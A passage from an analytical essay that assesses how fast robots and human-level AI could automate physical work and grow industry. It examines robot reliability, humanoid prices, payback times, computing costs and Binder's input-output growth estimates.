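Brooks complained that robots shown doing one task with human-like hands can't do others. He cited fifteen challenge tasks proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. According to Binder, Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within months, using cameras and simple grippers. But the company had trained its model further for the individual tasks, so the result is better evidence of what cameras and grippers can do than of how general the model is. Holson has since set harder tasks, which no robot has yet done.

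The π0.7 tests come closer to measuring generality. Robots entered four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data and followed sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying up and wiping spills. Ai and colleagues report that success rates often exceed 90% on tasks the model has trained on but fall to 60–80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

The robot needs more help with longer tasks. It failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which it had never trained on, but could do the job when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used those spoken steps to train a planner, without recording any new arm movements for the task, and the robot did about as well without the person. This is probably the best recent evidence for Binder's argument, because the coach contributed only words, and a human-level AI system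 could supply those. But the tasks involved kitchen appliances and lasted no more than five minutes. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks of more than ten minutes, which is still much shorter than a pump overhaul.

Results on simulated household tasks are weaker. In *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026), a model completed 81% of single tasks of a kind it had trained on, 60% of familiar multi-step tasks, and 31% of multi-step tasks it had not seen, for an overall score of 58%. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports 57% on the same benchmark for a model that had learned from more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements. That is about 50 years of full-time work, far more than a human apprentice needs. If robots keep learning this inefficiently, data will remain scarce. Human-level AI would presumably learn faster, since learning quickly from little experience is part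 of what people do at work.

A model that scores well on tests may still fail when its surroundings change. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) cites experiments in which a model handled several changes one at a time but failed when they were combined. On a building site, the light, the clutter and the position of the parts can all change at once.

Tests on real robots also tend to be small. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a robot scored 92.5% on short, familiar tasks, with ten attempts per task. Ten attempts can't establish high reliability, because a robot with a true success rate of 74% still has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Showing 99% reliability with the usual 95% confidence would take about 300 attempts without a failure.

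### Why reliability matters

Small error rates add up over a long job. If a job has 100 steps and the robot succeeds at each 99% of the time, it completes the job 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it completes the job 90% of the time. The table's figures apply when errors are independent and any uncorrected error ruins the job.

| Success per step | 20-step job | 100-step job | 500-step job |
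|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

Robots can reach the higher rows by getting better at recovering from errors, even if they stay just as clumsy. Suppose a robot fumbles one step in a hundred, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors. Its effective success rate per step is then 99.9%, and it finishes the 100-step job 90% of the time instead of 37%. A robot that drops a washer on the bench can pick it up again, but if the washer falls into the pump casing unnoticed, the job fails even if the other 99 steps went well. The lack of touch also makes errors harder to notice, because a half-seated connector can look exactly like a properly seated one.

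The robots now in commercial use rely on people for much of this recovery. Physical Intelligence (2026) published two customers' accounts of how its models perform in daily work. Ultra, which packs online orders in warehouses, reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Weave, which folds clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, found that adding its own data to the model's initial training halved staff interventions per load. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives 92% autonomy for the laundry robot and 165 items an hour for the packing robot, about one every 22 seconds.

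These are the companies' own figures, and neither company gives its robots' uptime or compares their speed with people's. Weave measures autonomy as a share of working time. If Ultra does too, people controlled its robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could then look after at most 28 robots, and fewer in practice, because robots sometimes get stuck at the same time. That would save a lot of labour, but the number of people available would still limit how many robots could be used.

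However, the people who rescue these robots have remote jobs in Binder's sense, since they see through the robot's cameras and act through its grippers. If nobody on site has to step in as well, AI that could do every remote job could replace them, and existing robots could pack and fold without human help. This supports the claim that robots are held back by a lack of intelligence, at least for light work with soft or boxed goods. Two Physical Intelligence researchers make the same claim about robotics in general in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, though they have a commercial interest in it because their company sells AI for robots.

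### Harnesses and pumps

Robots cannot yet do either of the two example jobs, though they are learning parts of harness work. *eRLT* (2026) describes training a robot to insert USB connectors using 80 practice runs and motherboard ribbon cables using 90, with a person helping when necessary. Other machines cut, strip and crimp wire. But according to Binder, no machine routes a whole harness, and laboratory robots are only starting to guide single wires into clamps. He expects human-level AI to help a lot here, because predicting how a cable will bend is largely a problem of intelligence.

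Pump repair depends more on access. A human-level AI system could diagnose the fault and plan the work, and a robot could clamp itself to the frame to apply enough force to a bolt. Binder expects work on fasteners and connectors that the robot can't see to be automated last. He guesses that engineers forced to automate everything today would fail at a few percent of tasks.

Redesigning equipment could shrink that remainder. A repair robot could pull out the whole pump as a module and send it to a workshop, as airlines and data centres already replace faulty units instead of repairing them in place. New plants could use locating pins and connectors designed for robots. Older plants would still need people for some repairs, unless their owners scrapped the equipment that robots couldn't reach.

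## What would a robot worker cost?

Even if a robot can do a job, few firms will buy it unless it does the job more cheaply than a person. Its owner pays for the robot's body, the computing that directs it, electricity, maintenance and installation. A common measure is payback time, which is how long the robot must work to produce value equal to its cost. Estimates range from six weeks to more than a century, depending on the assumptions.

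### What robots sell for today

The cheapest humanoids now cost less than a small car. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells its G1 for $13,500 and up. It stands 127 cm tall, weighs about 35 kg and runs for about two hours on a charge, according to *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире (по версии самой Unitree)* (2026). In June 2026 the company cut the starting price of another humanoid, the R1, from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026).

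*How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026), from RethinkX, a think tank that is optimistic about robots, puts the cheapest full-size machines at well under $20,000 and high-end industrial models in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Tesla's $20,000 figure for its Optimus humanoid is a target for mass production, not a current price.

None of the robots sold at these prices can replace a worker yet. Unitree's customers are mostly universities and government-backed projects, according to The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing*. Low prices can also mean higher costs later. In Understanding AI's *I spent $4,000 on a robot dog from China*, an engineer at a rival robotics firm says Unitree's motors tend to wear out sooner than those in some other brands.

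On the other hand, robots sell for well above what they cost to make. *宇树科技 IPO路演* (郑, 2026), a newspaper report on Unitree's share sale, puts the company's gross margin on humanoids at 63% in 2025, down from 88% in 2023. Manufacturing thus accounted for about 37% of the average selling price. At that ratio, the basic G1 would cost about $5,000 to make, though the margin on the cheapest version is probably thinner. Prices could therefore fall a long way without better technology, and Unitree's prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), lists price competition among its risks.

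Robot arms are a much more mature product. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 of them in 2025, compared with 16,000 humanoids. But programming an arm often costs more than the arm itself. In a hypothetical example, a $30,000 arm might need $90,000 of programming. Human-level AI would remove most of the programming cost, but the owner would still pay for safety fences, wiring and mounts.

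### Two short payback times

Binder's estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* is more optimistic. He supposes that a $30,000 humanoid works all 8,760 hours of the year and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. It would then do $262,800 worth of work a year (8,760 × $30) and repay its price in about six weeks.

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar compare a $100,000 robot with a manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. They assume that the robot works three times as many hours and, because AI directs it with the skill of the best workers, gets twice as much done per hour. Its work is then worth $40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year, which covers its price in five months.

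The two robots earn nearly the same, so almost all the difference comes from the price of the body. Binder's $30,000 is a guess at the price under mass production. He writes that humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and that mass production could plausibly bring the price below $100,000. At $100,000, his robot would earn back its price in four and a half months.

The earnings estimates are also optimistic. Binder's robot never stops for repairs or charging. Davidson and Hadshar's robot has time for both, but has to be twice as productive as an average worker. At average productivity, its payback time would be ten months. Today's teleoperated robots are several times slower than people, so even average productivity would take a big improvement. In Binder's favour, $30 an hour leaves out benefits, breaks and management, none of which an employer has to pay for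 with a robot.

Both calculations value the robot's work at today's wages. This makes sense for the first robots, but when there are many, they will compete with each other and their work will sell for less.

Even if a robot pays for itself in five months, the number of robots could take longer than that to double. As Davidson and Hadshar explain, a robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and doubling the number of robots means building more factories. If a factory's cost is normally spread over ten years of production but has to be recovered in one, the factory cost per robot is ten times as high. Building factories in a hurry raises it further. With these two corrections, their estimate of the doubling time rises to one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar then reduce it to about a year or less, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers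 whose salaries are part of a robot's cost.

### The cost of the computing

Nobody knows how much computing human-level AI will need, so Binder uses an estimate for the human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, expressed the requirement in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of arithmetic steps, such as additions and multiplications, done each second.

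Carlsmith's main method is to count the signals that pass between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between its cells, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s overall. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1 PFLOP/s, is enough.

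The range spans four orders of magnitude, and the true figure could lie outside it. Carlsmith also scaled up artificial neural networks that imitate the retina and got 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, which he treats as weak evidence that the main range is too low. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These figures are for hardware only, and he warns that the right software may be very hard to create.

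Binder estimates what the 1 PFLOP/s would cost. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 PFLOP/s and costs $275,000, or about $425,000 with its share of the data centre's building, cooling and power equipment. A person works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so replacing one takes an average of 0.23 PFLOP/s over the year. One server can therefore replace about 130 people. At $70,000 each, those people would cost $9.1 million a year, so the server and its share of the data centre pay for themselves in 17 days. Binder gives the payback time as "about a week", which doesn't follow from his inputs, but this doesn't affect his growth rates because his model uses 0.05 years, or 18 days.

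The uncertainty about the brain's computing power matters far more. The computing pays for itself in four hours at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and in 4.7 years at the top. Early human-level AI could be expensive even if the central estimate is right, because its software might use computing less efficiently than the brain does.

A robot that works around the clock needs the full 1 PFLOP/s continuously, which takes a thirtieth of a server, or about $14,000 of data-centre capital. Adding this to the $30,000 price of the body lengthens Binder's payback time from six weeks to nearly nine. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the computing would cost $1.4 million per robot, and the body would be a very small part of the total price.

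In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates the cost of computing from the price of an existing AI service. He starts from the 300 or so tokens (fragments of words) that a person can take in or produce each minute, and multiplies by ten to allow for video. The resulting 180,000 tokens an hour would have cost about $10 with o1, then OpenAI's most expensive model. By comparison, 1 PFLOP/s costs 67 cents an hour at the rental price Binder uses, $2.50 per chip per hour. Todd expects algorithms to become three times as efficient each year, which would reduce his $10 to less than 2 cents within six years.

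The table is based on Binder's $30,000 price for a robot body and Todd's assumptions that a robot lasts three years and that maintenance costs a third of its price each year. The costs are for a robot that runs around the clock.

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Body | $30,000 over three years | $1.14 |
| Maintenance | $10,000 a year | $1.14 |
| Computing | 1 PFLOP/s at rental prices | $0.67 |
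| Electricity for the body | 1 kW at 10 cents per kWh | $0.10 |
| Total | | $3.05 |

Installation that cost as much as the body would add another $1.14. With a $100,000 body, the total before installation would be about $8.40. Electricity hardly matters in either case. Maintenance matters as much as the body, but its figure has the least evidence because no humanoid has yet done years of factory work.

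### A slower robot and a cheaper worker

Suppose a $100,000 robot works at half human speed, runs for half the hours in the year and needs $10,000 of upkeep annually. It runs for 4,380 hours and does 2,190 hours' worth of human work, only slightly more than one full-time employee does in a year. At $30 an hour, that work is worth $65,700. After upkeep, $55,700 is left, so the robot pays for itself in about 1.8 years. That is still a good investment if the robot lasts three years or more.

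At $5 an hour, the same work is worth $10,950 a year. Upkeep leaves only $950 of that, so recovering the robot's price would take 105 years. Computing at 67 cents an hour would cost another $2,900 a year, so the owner would lose money by running the robot.

The next table shows how payback time depends on the cost of the labour the robot replaces. The figures leave out computing, electricity and installation. Upkeep for the $10,000 robot is calculated at Todd's rate.

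| Robot | Labour at $30 an hour | At $15 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000, full speed, all hours, no upkeep | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 8 months |
| $100,000, half speed, half the hours, $10,000 upkeep | 1.8 years | 4.4 years | 105 years |
| $10,000, half speed, half the hours, $3,300 upkeep | 8 weeks | 4 months | 16 months |

A robot costs roughly the same wherever it works, but wages are several times higher in some countries than in others. Firms in rich countries would therefore have reason to automate first, while workers in low-wage countries would remain cheaper than robots for longer. If the $100,000 robot in the second row lasted five years, it would break even only where labour cost at least about $14 an hour.

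Low wages would probably delay the adoption of robots but not prevent it. Growth would eventually raise wages enough to make robots worth buying, and robots might become cheap enough before then. The $10,000 robot is as slow and as often idle as the $100,000 one, yet it repays its price in 16 months even where wages are $5 an hour. Once robots are that cheap, low-wage countries might lose one of their main attractions for manufacturers, because a factory owner could get cheap labour anywhere by buying robots.

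### How far could prices fall?

Manufactured goods usually get cheaper as firms gain practice in making them. An experience curve describes this as a constant percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. Todd starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 when the industry makes 10,000 a year, and assumes that costs fall 20% per doubling, as they did for solar energy. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, and 0.8^10 is 0.107, so the cost falls to roughly $10,000. (Todd uses yearly output instead of the cumulative total, but the two rise together if growth is steady.)

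The result depends heavily on the 20% figure. Todd mentions estimates of 5–40% for other industries. At 5%, ten doublings would only reduce the cost to $60,000, and at 40% they would reduce it to $600. A fall of 20% per doubling halves the cost in about three doublings, which matches the figure Davidson and Hadshar cite for the economy as a whole. They also cite an estimate for robots in which one doubling halves the cost, but the investment firm that made it didn't publish its data.

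We can't tell from recent price cuts which figure is right. Chinese and American firms shipped about 22,500 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to estimates in Hindustan Times' *China's humanoid robots are moving faster*. That is a yearly rate of 45,000, about two doublings above Todd's starting point. If the price falls 20% with each doubling, a $100,000 robot should now cost a little over $60,000. Some humanoids sell for far less, but many of them are much smaller. Unitree's G1, for example, is smaller and cheaper than the full-size H1 that preceded it, so part of the fall in the company's average price comes from selling smaller robots.

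Todd suggests that costs could eventually fall well below $10,000, because a humanoid contains only about a tenth as much material as a car. He estimates $1,000 on that basis, then doubles it to allow for the parts that control fine movement. This is the weakest part of the projection, since the weight of a precision part has little to do with its cost. A reader who replied to Todd similarly argued that electric cars are simple and tolerate large errors, whereas a robot with hundreds of moving joints needs tight tolerances and slow calibration, so going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years.

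The objection seems too strong for simple robots, given that Unitree has already made at least 10,000 G1s. The parts in question are mostly reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation. Denain and Rivière point out that reducers need accuracy to within micrometres, which is far less demanding than chipmaking and doesn't require clean rooms. The objection is more convincing for hands. A humanoid already needs 20 to 40 reducers, and hands as complex as those of Tesla's current Optimus, with about 50 actuators each, could triple that number or more.

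### Humanoids or specialised machines?

Binder bases his calculation on humanoids because they replace people directly, which keeps the arithmetic simple. He doesn't expect them to be the cheapest way to automate most work. For deliveries, a self-driving van would make more sense than a humanoid driving an ordinary one.

A humanoid's owner pays for parts that many jobs don't need. The G1 has 23 to 43 motorised joints, depending on the version, while a typical industrial arm has six. Legs are useful on stairs, but wheels are faster and use less energy on flat floors. An arm bolted to a workbench can run on mains power, so it doesn't need to stop every two hours to charge.

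However, humanoids have some economic advantages beyond fitting into workplaces designed for people. If one model can do thousands of jobs, its manufacturer can sell millions of copies and quickly lower the cost of each as it gains production experience. Makers of specialised machines have to spread their design costs over fewer sales, although human-level AI would make design much cheaper.

A humanoid can also switch to another job when one runs out. Over three years, a $20,000 specialised machine used for two hours a day would cost $9.13 per hour of use, while a $30,000 humanoid used for 20 hours a day would cost $1.37. The specialised machine would be cheaper per hour if it had more than about 13 hours of work a day, which factories making identical parts around the clock could easily provide. Repair work is less predictable, so a humanoid, or an arm on a wheeled base, would more often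 be worth the extra cost there.

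## How fast could automated industry copy itself with today's methods?

The steelworks, power stations and machine plants behind a robot take much longer to repay their cost than the robot does, so the robot's payback time doesn't show how fast the economy could double. Binder uses input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, to work out how fast the whole loop of factories could grow.

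### What each industry needs from the others

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. His tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. As Binder recounts, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The US Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. This takes so long that the latest detailed set covers 2017. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment in each industry.

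In an economy without trade or household consumption, output has three uses. Industries use some of it up in making other goods, as carmakers do with steel. Some of it replaces worn-out capital, and the rest becomes new capital. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expresses this balance as

(I − A − D)x = gBx

where

- x is the list of yearly outputs, with one number for each industry
- A gives the intermediate inputs, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars
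- D gives the goods each industry needs every year to replace worn-out capital, per unit of its output
- B gives the capital each industry must have installed, per unit of its yearly output
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so that Ix is simply total output
- g is the growth rate, which is the same for every industry.

The left side is the output that remains after intermediate inputs and replacement. The right side is the new capital needed for all industries to grow at rate g. Labour doesn't appear because the simplest version assumes that robots and AI work for free, though Binder adds their cost later.

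### An economy with two goods

Suppose an economy makes only materials and machines. Producing a unit of materials a year uses up 0.2 units of materials and requires 1 unit of installed machines. Producing a unit of machines a year uses up 0.4 units of materials and 0.1 units of machines, and requires 0.5 units of installed machines. A tenth of the installed machines wear out each year.

If the economy makes 1 unit of materials, it uses 0.2 of that to make the materials themselves. The other 0.8 is enough for 2 units of machines. Making the materials takes 1 unit of installed machines, and making the machines takes another (2 × 0.5), so the capital stock is 2 units. Of the 2 units of new machines, 0.2 go into making other machines and 0.2 replace worn-out ones. The remaining 1.6 enlarge the capital stock, so

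g = 1.6 / 2 = 0.8

and the economy doubles in 0.693/0.8 = 0.87 years, or about ten months.

No other mix can sustain faster growth. If the economy made only 1 unit of machines for each unit of materials, half the spare materials would go to waste and growth would drop to 0.5. If it tried to make more than 2 units, it would run out of materials. With a stockpile of materials, it could use every machine to make more machines and grow at a rate of 1.7, but only until the stockpile ran out.

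A more general proof uses prices. If a unit of materials costs 1.125 times as much as a unit of machines, both industries earn exactly 80% a year on their capital after paying for inputs and wear. Since neither can earn more, no combination of the two can make the total value of capital grow faster than 80% a year.

The same logic applies to hundreds of industries. The Perron-Frobenius theorem shows that the equation has only one solution in which every industry has positive output. In that solution, g is the maximum growth rate and x gives the proportions needed to sustain it. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes the original problem, which is to find the largest factor by which every good's output can exceed its input in each period. It also cites "turnpike theorems", which show that the best long-term plans stay close to this path of fastest expansion. For example, the way to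 make as many shoes as possible in twenty years is to spend most of that time building up machinery and steel, then switch to shoes near the end.

The maximum growth rate depends heavily on how much capital is needed to produce each unit of output. If both industries in the example needed twice as many machines, the capital stock would be 4 units, of which 0.4 would wear out each year. Only 1.4 units would be left for growth, so g would be 1.4/4 = 0.35 and the economy would take two years to double. The growth rate falls by more than half because a larger stock also needs more replacements.

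### From two goods to 398

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* solves the equation for 398 US industries, using the 2017 tables. To the $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings, Binder adds $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities, because private industry depends on them.

The table gives the maximum growth rate per year. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

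| | Current use | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The columns differ in utilisation, meaning how much of the time, and how fully, industry uses its equipment. In the "full production" column, every machine runs throughout the plant's present working hours. In the "emergency" column, plants run day and night as in wartime but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last column allows no stops, so it is a theoretical limit. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. His main result is therefore a growth rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year before consumption, which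 means doubling every 14 to 9 months. If plants kept their present hours, the rate would be 0.45, which means doubling about every 18 months.

Robots and computing have a small effect because they are cheap compared with the rest of industry. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees, so replacing a dollar of yearly wages for manual work takes about ten cents' worth of robot. Computing adds another five cents. In the fastest-growing economy, robots account for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, while construction's share rises from 4.7% to 19.5% and machinery's from 1.1% to 17.1%. Binder warns against taking these shares literally, since prices would change.

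If robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth at emergency utilisation falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. At current utilisation, the doubling time rises to just over two years. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly, but in his own figures it cuts growth by about 40%. Robot costs this high are also plausible. The $100,000 robot in the previous section, which works at half speed for half the hours, costs 13 times as much per unit of work as Binder's.

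The results are not peculiar to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using coarser data with 45 industries. He set aside Ireland, where multinationals report profits earned elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look faulty. The maximum rates for the other sixteen range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, the same as the United States on this data. The sample doesn't include China, the largest manufacturer. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that developing countries might have higher maximum rates because they use more labour and less machinery, but Binder couldn't find detailed enough tables to check.

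### Waiting for new factories

A construction lag is the time between committing materials to new capital and getting output from it. Today's prices already include some of the cost of waiting. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the cost of a factory. In an economy that doubles every ten months, everything else grows fivefold in two years, so the same delay is far more expensive.

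Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the effect with a one-industry model. If an economy would grow at rate a without delays, a lag of T years reduces its growth rate to the g that solves

g = a × e^(−gT)

The last factor appears because the capital that comes into use today was made from output T years ago, when the economy was smaller. In the two-good economy, where a is 0.8, growth falls to 0.59 with a six-month lag on additional machines, 0.49 with a one-year lag, and 0.38 with a two-year lag. At 0.38, the economy still doubles every 22 months. Long lags also reduce the benefit of other improvements. With a two-year lag, doubling a to 1.6 raises growth only from 0.38 to 0.54.

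Most factories take one or two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The average lag between committing materials and opening the factory is about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually. Binder's summary assumes an average lag of six months for structures, which corresponds to a one-year build, so his result doesn't depend on building as fast as Tesla did.

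Binder is more optimistic about equipment. He assumes an average lag of one month, but specialised machines can take over a year to deliver. In his calculations with robot and computing costs but ordinary mining, a six-month lag for both structures and equipment reduces growth at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.58 per year. If construction is unusually slow, with a two-year lag for structures and six months for equipment, growth falls to 0.46 per year, and the economy still doubles every year and a half.

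In Part 3, Binder gives each industry its own lag, including time for transporting materials and for commissioning difficult plants such as chip factories. This gives growth of 0.68, compared with 0.63 for two uniform lags. The result is less reassuring than it looks, because the detailed version also makes more optimistic assumptions. It removes all time spent on permits and assumes that every physical step matches the fastest example anywhere. It also leaves out order backlogs for items such as turbines and transformers, on the grounds that time in a queue is not production time. That is reasonable for an economy already growing in the right proportions, but backlogs could matter a great deal before the economy reaches that point.

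### How much would people consume?

The calculations so far assume that owners reinvest everything. If owners in the two-good economy instead let people consume half of the machines left after upkeep, for example as cars, growth halves to 0.4. Binder gets a similar result for the full economy. When it reinvests half its output, the economy and consumption both double every 20 months.

To estimate how much people would choose to reinvest, Part 1 uses a standard formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

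g = (G − r) / θ

G is the maximum growth rate and r is the rate at which people discount the future. θ measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. At θ = 1, a person with twice the consumption values one more unit half as much, and at θ = 2, a quarter as much. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer for θ was 1 and the average was 1.35.

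With G at 0.59, θ at 1.35 and no discounting, growth is 0.44 per year and the economy doubles in 19 months. A 10% annual chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything would raise r to 0.1 and the doubling time to 23 months. At θ = 1 with no discounting, the formula implies that people reinvest everything and consume nothing, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. Binder himself writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* Part 2 that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of savings in an economy changing this fast.

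The last row of Binder's summary table, which reflects a savings choice of this kind, gives growth of 0.32 to 0.57 a year in the two high-utilisation cases, or doubling every 26 to 15 months. At current utilisation, doubling takes three years. The table doesn't combine this savings choice with tenfold robot and computing costs. If those costs reduce growth by the same proportion as before, doubling would take about five years. That is slower than the headline figure but faster than today's rich economies, which take more than twenty years to double.

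Even people who care only about consumption could soon benefit from high saving. Suppose two economies have a maximum growth rate of 0.6 per year, and one reinvests 80% of its net output while the other reinvests 20%. The first initially consumes a quarter as much as the second but overtakes it in about four years. Competition between countries could also encourage saving. In Binder's example, two countries start at the same size with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 per year. If one reinvests all its net output and the other reinvests half, the first is about twice as large as the second after two years.

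### A check from US manufacturing

Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate, in their Forethought note, divides US manufacturing's physical capital by its annual value added, which is the value of its output minus the goods and services it bought. In 2022, the capital was $5.4 trillion and the value added was $2.6 trillion. The ratio is 2.1, so manufacturing takes about two years to produce value added equal to its capital. The note gives both amounts in billions rather than trillions. Its summary of the method also inverts the ratio, which would give a doubling time of half a year, but the calculation itself uses the correct ratio.

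The doubling time is two years only if new factories contribute nothing until the whole set is ready. If each one starts producing immediately, growth is 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 a year and doubling takes 17 months. If a tenth of the capital also wore out every year, growth would be 0.38 and doubling would take 22 months, which is close to the original two years.

Davidson and Hadshar rely on judgement to lower their estimate of the doubling time from two years to one. They expect running factories day and night to more than make up for the cost of the robots that replace workers, and better management by AI to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They think slow construction would lengthen it only slightly. Their data leave out the mines, power stations and railways that supply manufacturing. Electricity in particular needs a lot of capital, so data on factories alone may overstate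 productivity.

The forum summary of Forethought's note says that physical infrastructure could replicate itself about once a year, and the main text says "on the order of a year". But the appendix concludes that initial doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years", right after listing reasons to expect faster growth in the real world, such as help from human workers and the reuse of existing factories. One item in the list does fit a slower pace, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

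Without AI improvements, the manufacturing data support a doubling time of about two years, nearly twice the 1.1 years that Binder finds with free labour at current utilisation. The two estimates agree only on the order of magnitude. Both use US government data on the value of capital, so they could share the same errors.

### How far to trust the calculation

Input-output tables record dollars, while factories need tonnes and kilowatt-hours. Price changes don't affect the growth rate, because each entry can stand for a fixed physical amount, such as the steel a dollar bought in 2017. If materials in the two-good economy cost twice as much, the entries involving them would change, but the growth rate would still be 0.8. Dollar values can mislead, though, when an industry's products vary. A dollar's worth of machinery might be part of a lawnmower or part of a machine tool, and an economy that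 builds factories needs mostly machine tools. Binder also treats imports as if US industry had made them with its own methods.

The capital data are much coarser than the data on inputs. The government reports capital for only about 70 groups of industries, so each of the 398 industries gets the average for its group. A chip factory, for example, counts as needing no more capital per dollar of output than electronics as a whole. Averaging could hide an expensive supplier that the growing economy can't do without.

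Using less detail doesn't change the overall result much, however. When Binder repeated the calculation with 71 industries in Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, growth with free labour fell from 0.61 to 0.57. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* gives a theoretical reason to expect this by showing that in a simplified economy with many goods, the maximum growth rate depends mainly on the average ratio of outputs to inputs, and hardly at all on which industry supplies which. Real industries differ more than those in such a model, so the comparison with 71 industries is better evidence. But it tests only the effect of merging industries, and can't reveal differences within the 70 groups that the government never measured.

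Binder's use of the value of capital net of depreciation may be a larger problem. A ten-year-old lathe may have lost half its value and still cut as much metal as a new one. The accounts then count it as half a lathe, which makes capital look more productive than it is. In an economy that doubles every year, nearly all machines are new and count in full. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the two-good economy actually needed twice as many machines but none wore out. Growth would then be 0.45 instead of 0.8. Part 1 points out that much measured depreciation comes from obsolescence, which would stop if technology stood still. That would speed up growth, but Part 1 doesn't make the matching correction to the capital stock, which would slow it down.

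The figures for running around the clock also rest on uneven data. Binder uses a survey of plant operating hours for factories, but for construction and mining he uses workers' average weekly hours, 40 and 46, from employment statistics. Moving to 168 hours implies using construction equipment about four times as much. This may be possible on a building site that now closes at night, although concrete would still need time to harden. Many large mines already run day and night with several shifts, so we can infer little from a worker's 46-hour week about how much more their equipment could do. Binder also assumes that machines wear out at the same rate however much they are used. If wear rose in proportion to output, his growth rates would be about 0.025 lower at emergency utilisation and 0.09 lower in the limiting case. The emergency column therefore seems a better guide than the last one.

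Fixed recipes probably make the estimate too low. The 2017 methods save labour, which would be cheap, by using a lot of machinery, which would be scarce. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 as industry replaced workers with equipment. The recipes also include lunches and office space for employees. However, fixed recipes could also make the estimate too high, because they leave out poorer ores and shortages of particular inputs, for which Binder makes only a rough allowance. Leontief's success with steel shows that recipes can stay stable enough for a projection from 1945 to 1950, but it does not show that they would stay stable while an economy grows thirtyfold in five years.

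Binder discloses that AI models helped with all aspects of the project and that he wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance. Those appendices contain the equations and describe how he built the data, so mistakes there could affect every result. In May 2026 he revised the robot and computing costs, which lowered the growth rates moderately. Small inconsistencies remain. For example, with a lag of six months for structures and about one month for equipment, Part 1's table lists a growth rate of 0.66, but Part 3 cites it as 0.63. None comes close to overturning the result. The raw data are public, so an independent team could repeat the calculation.

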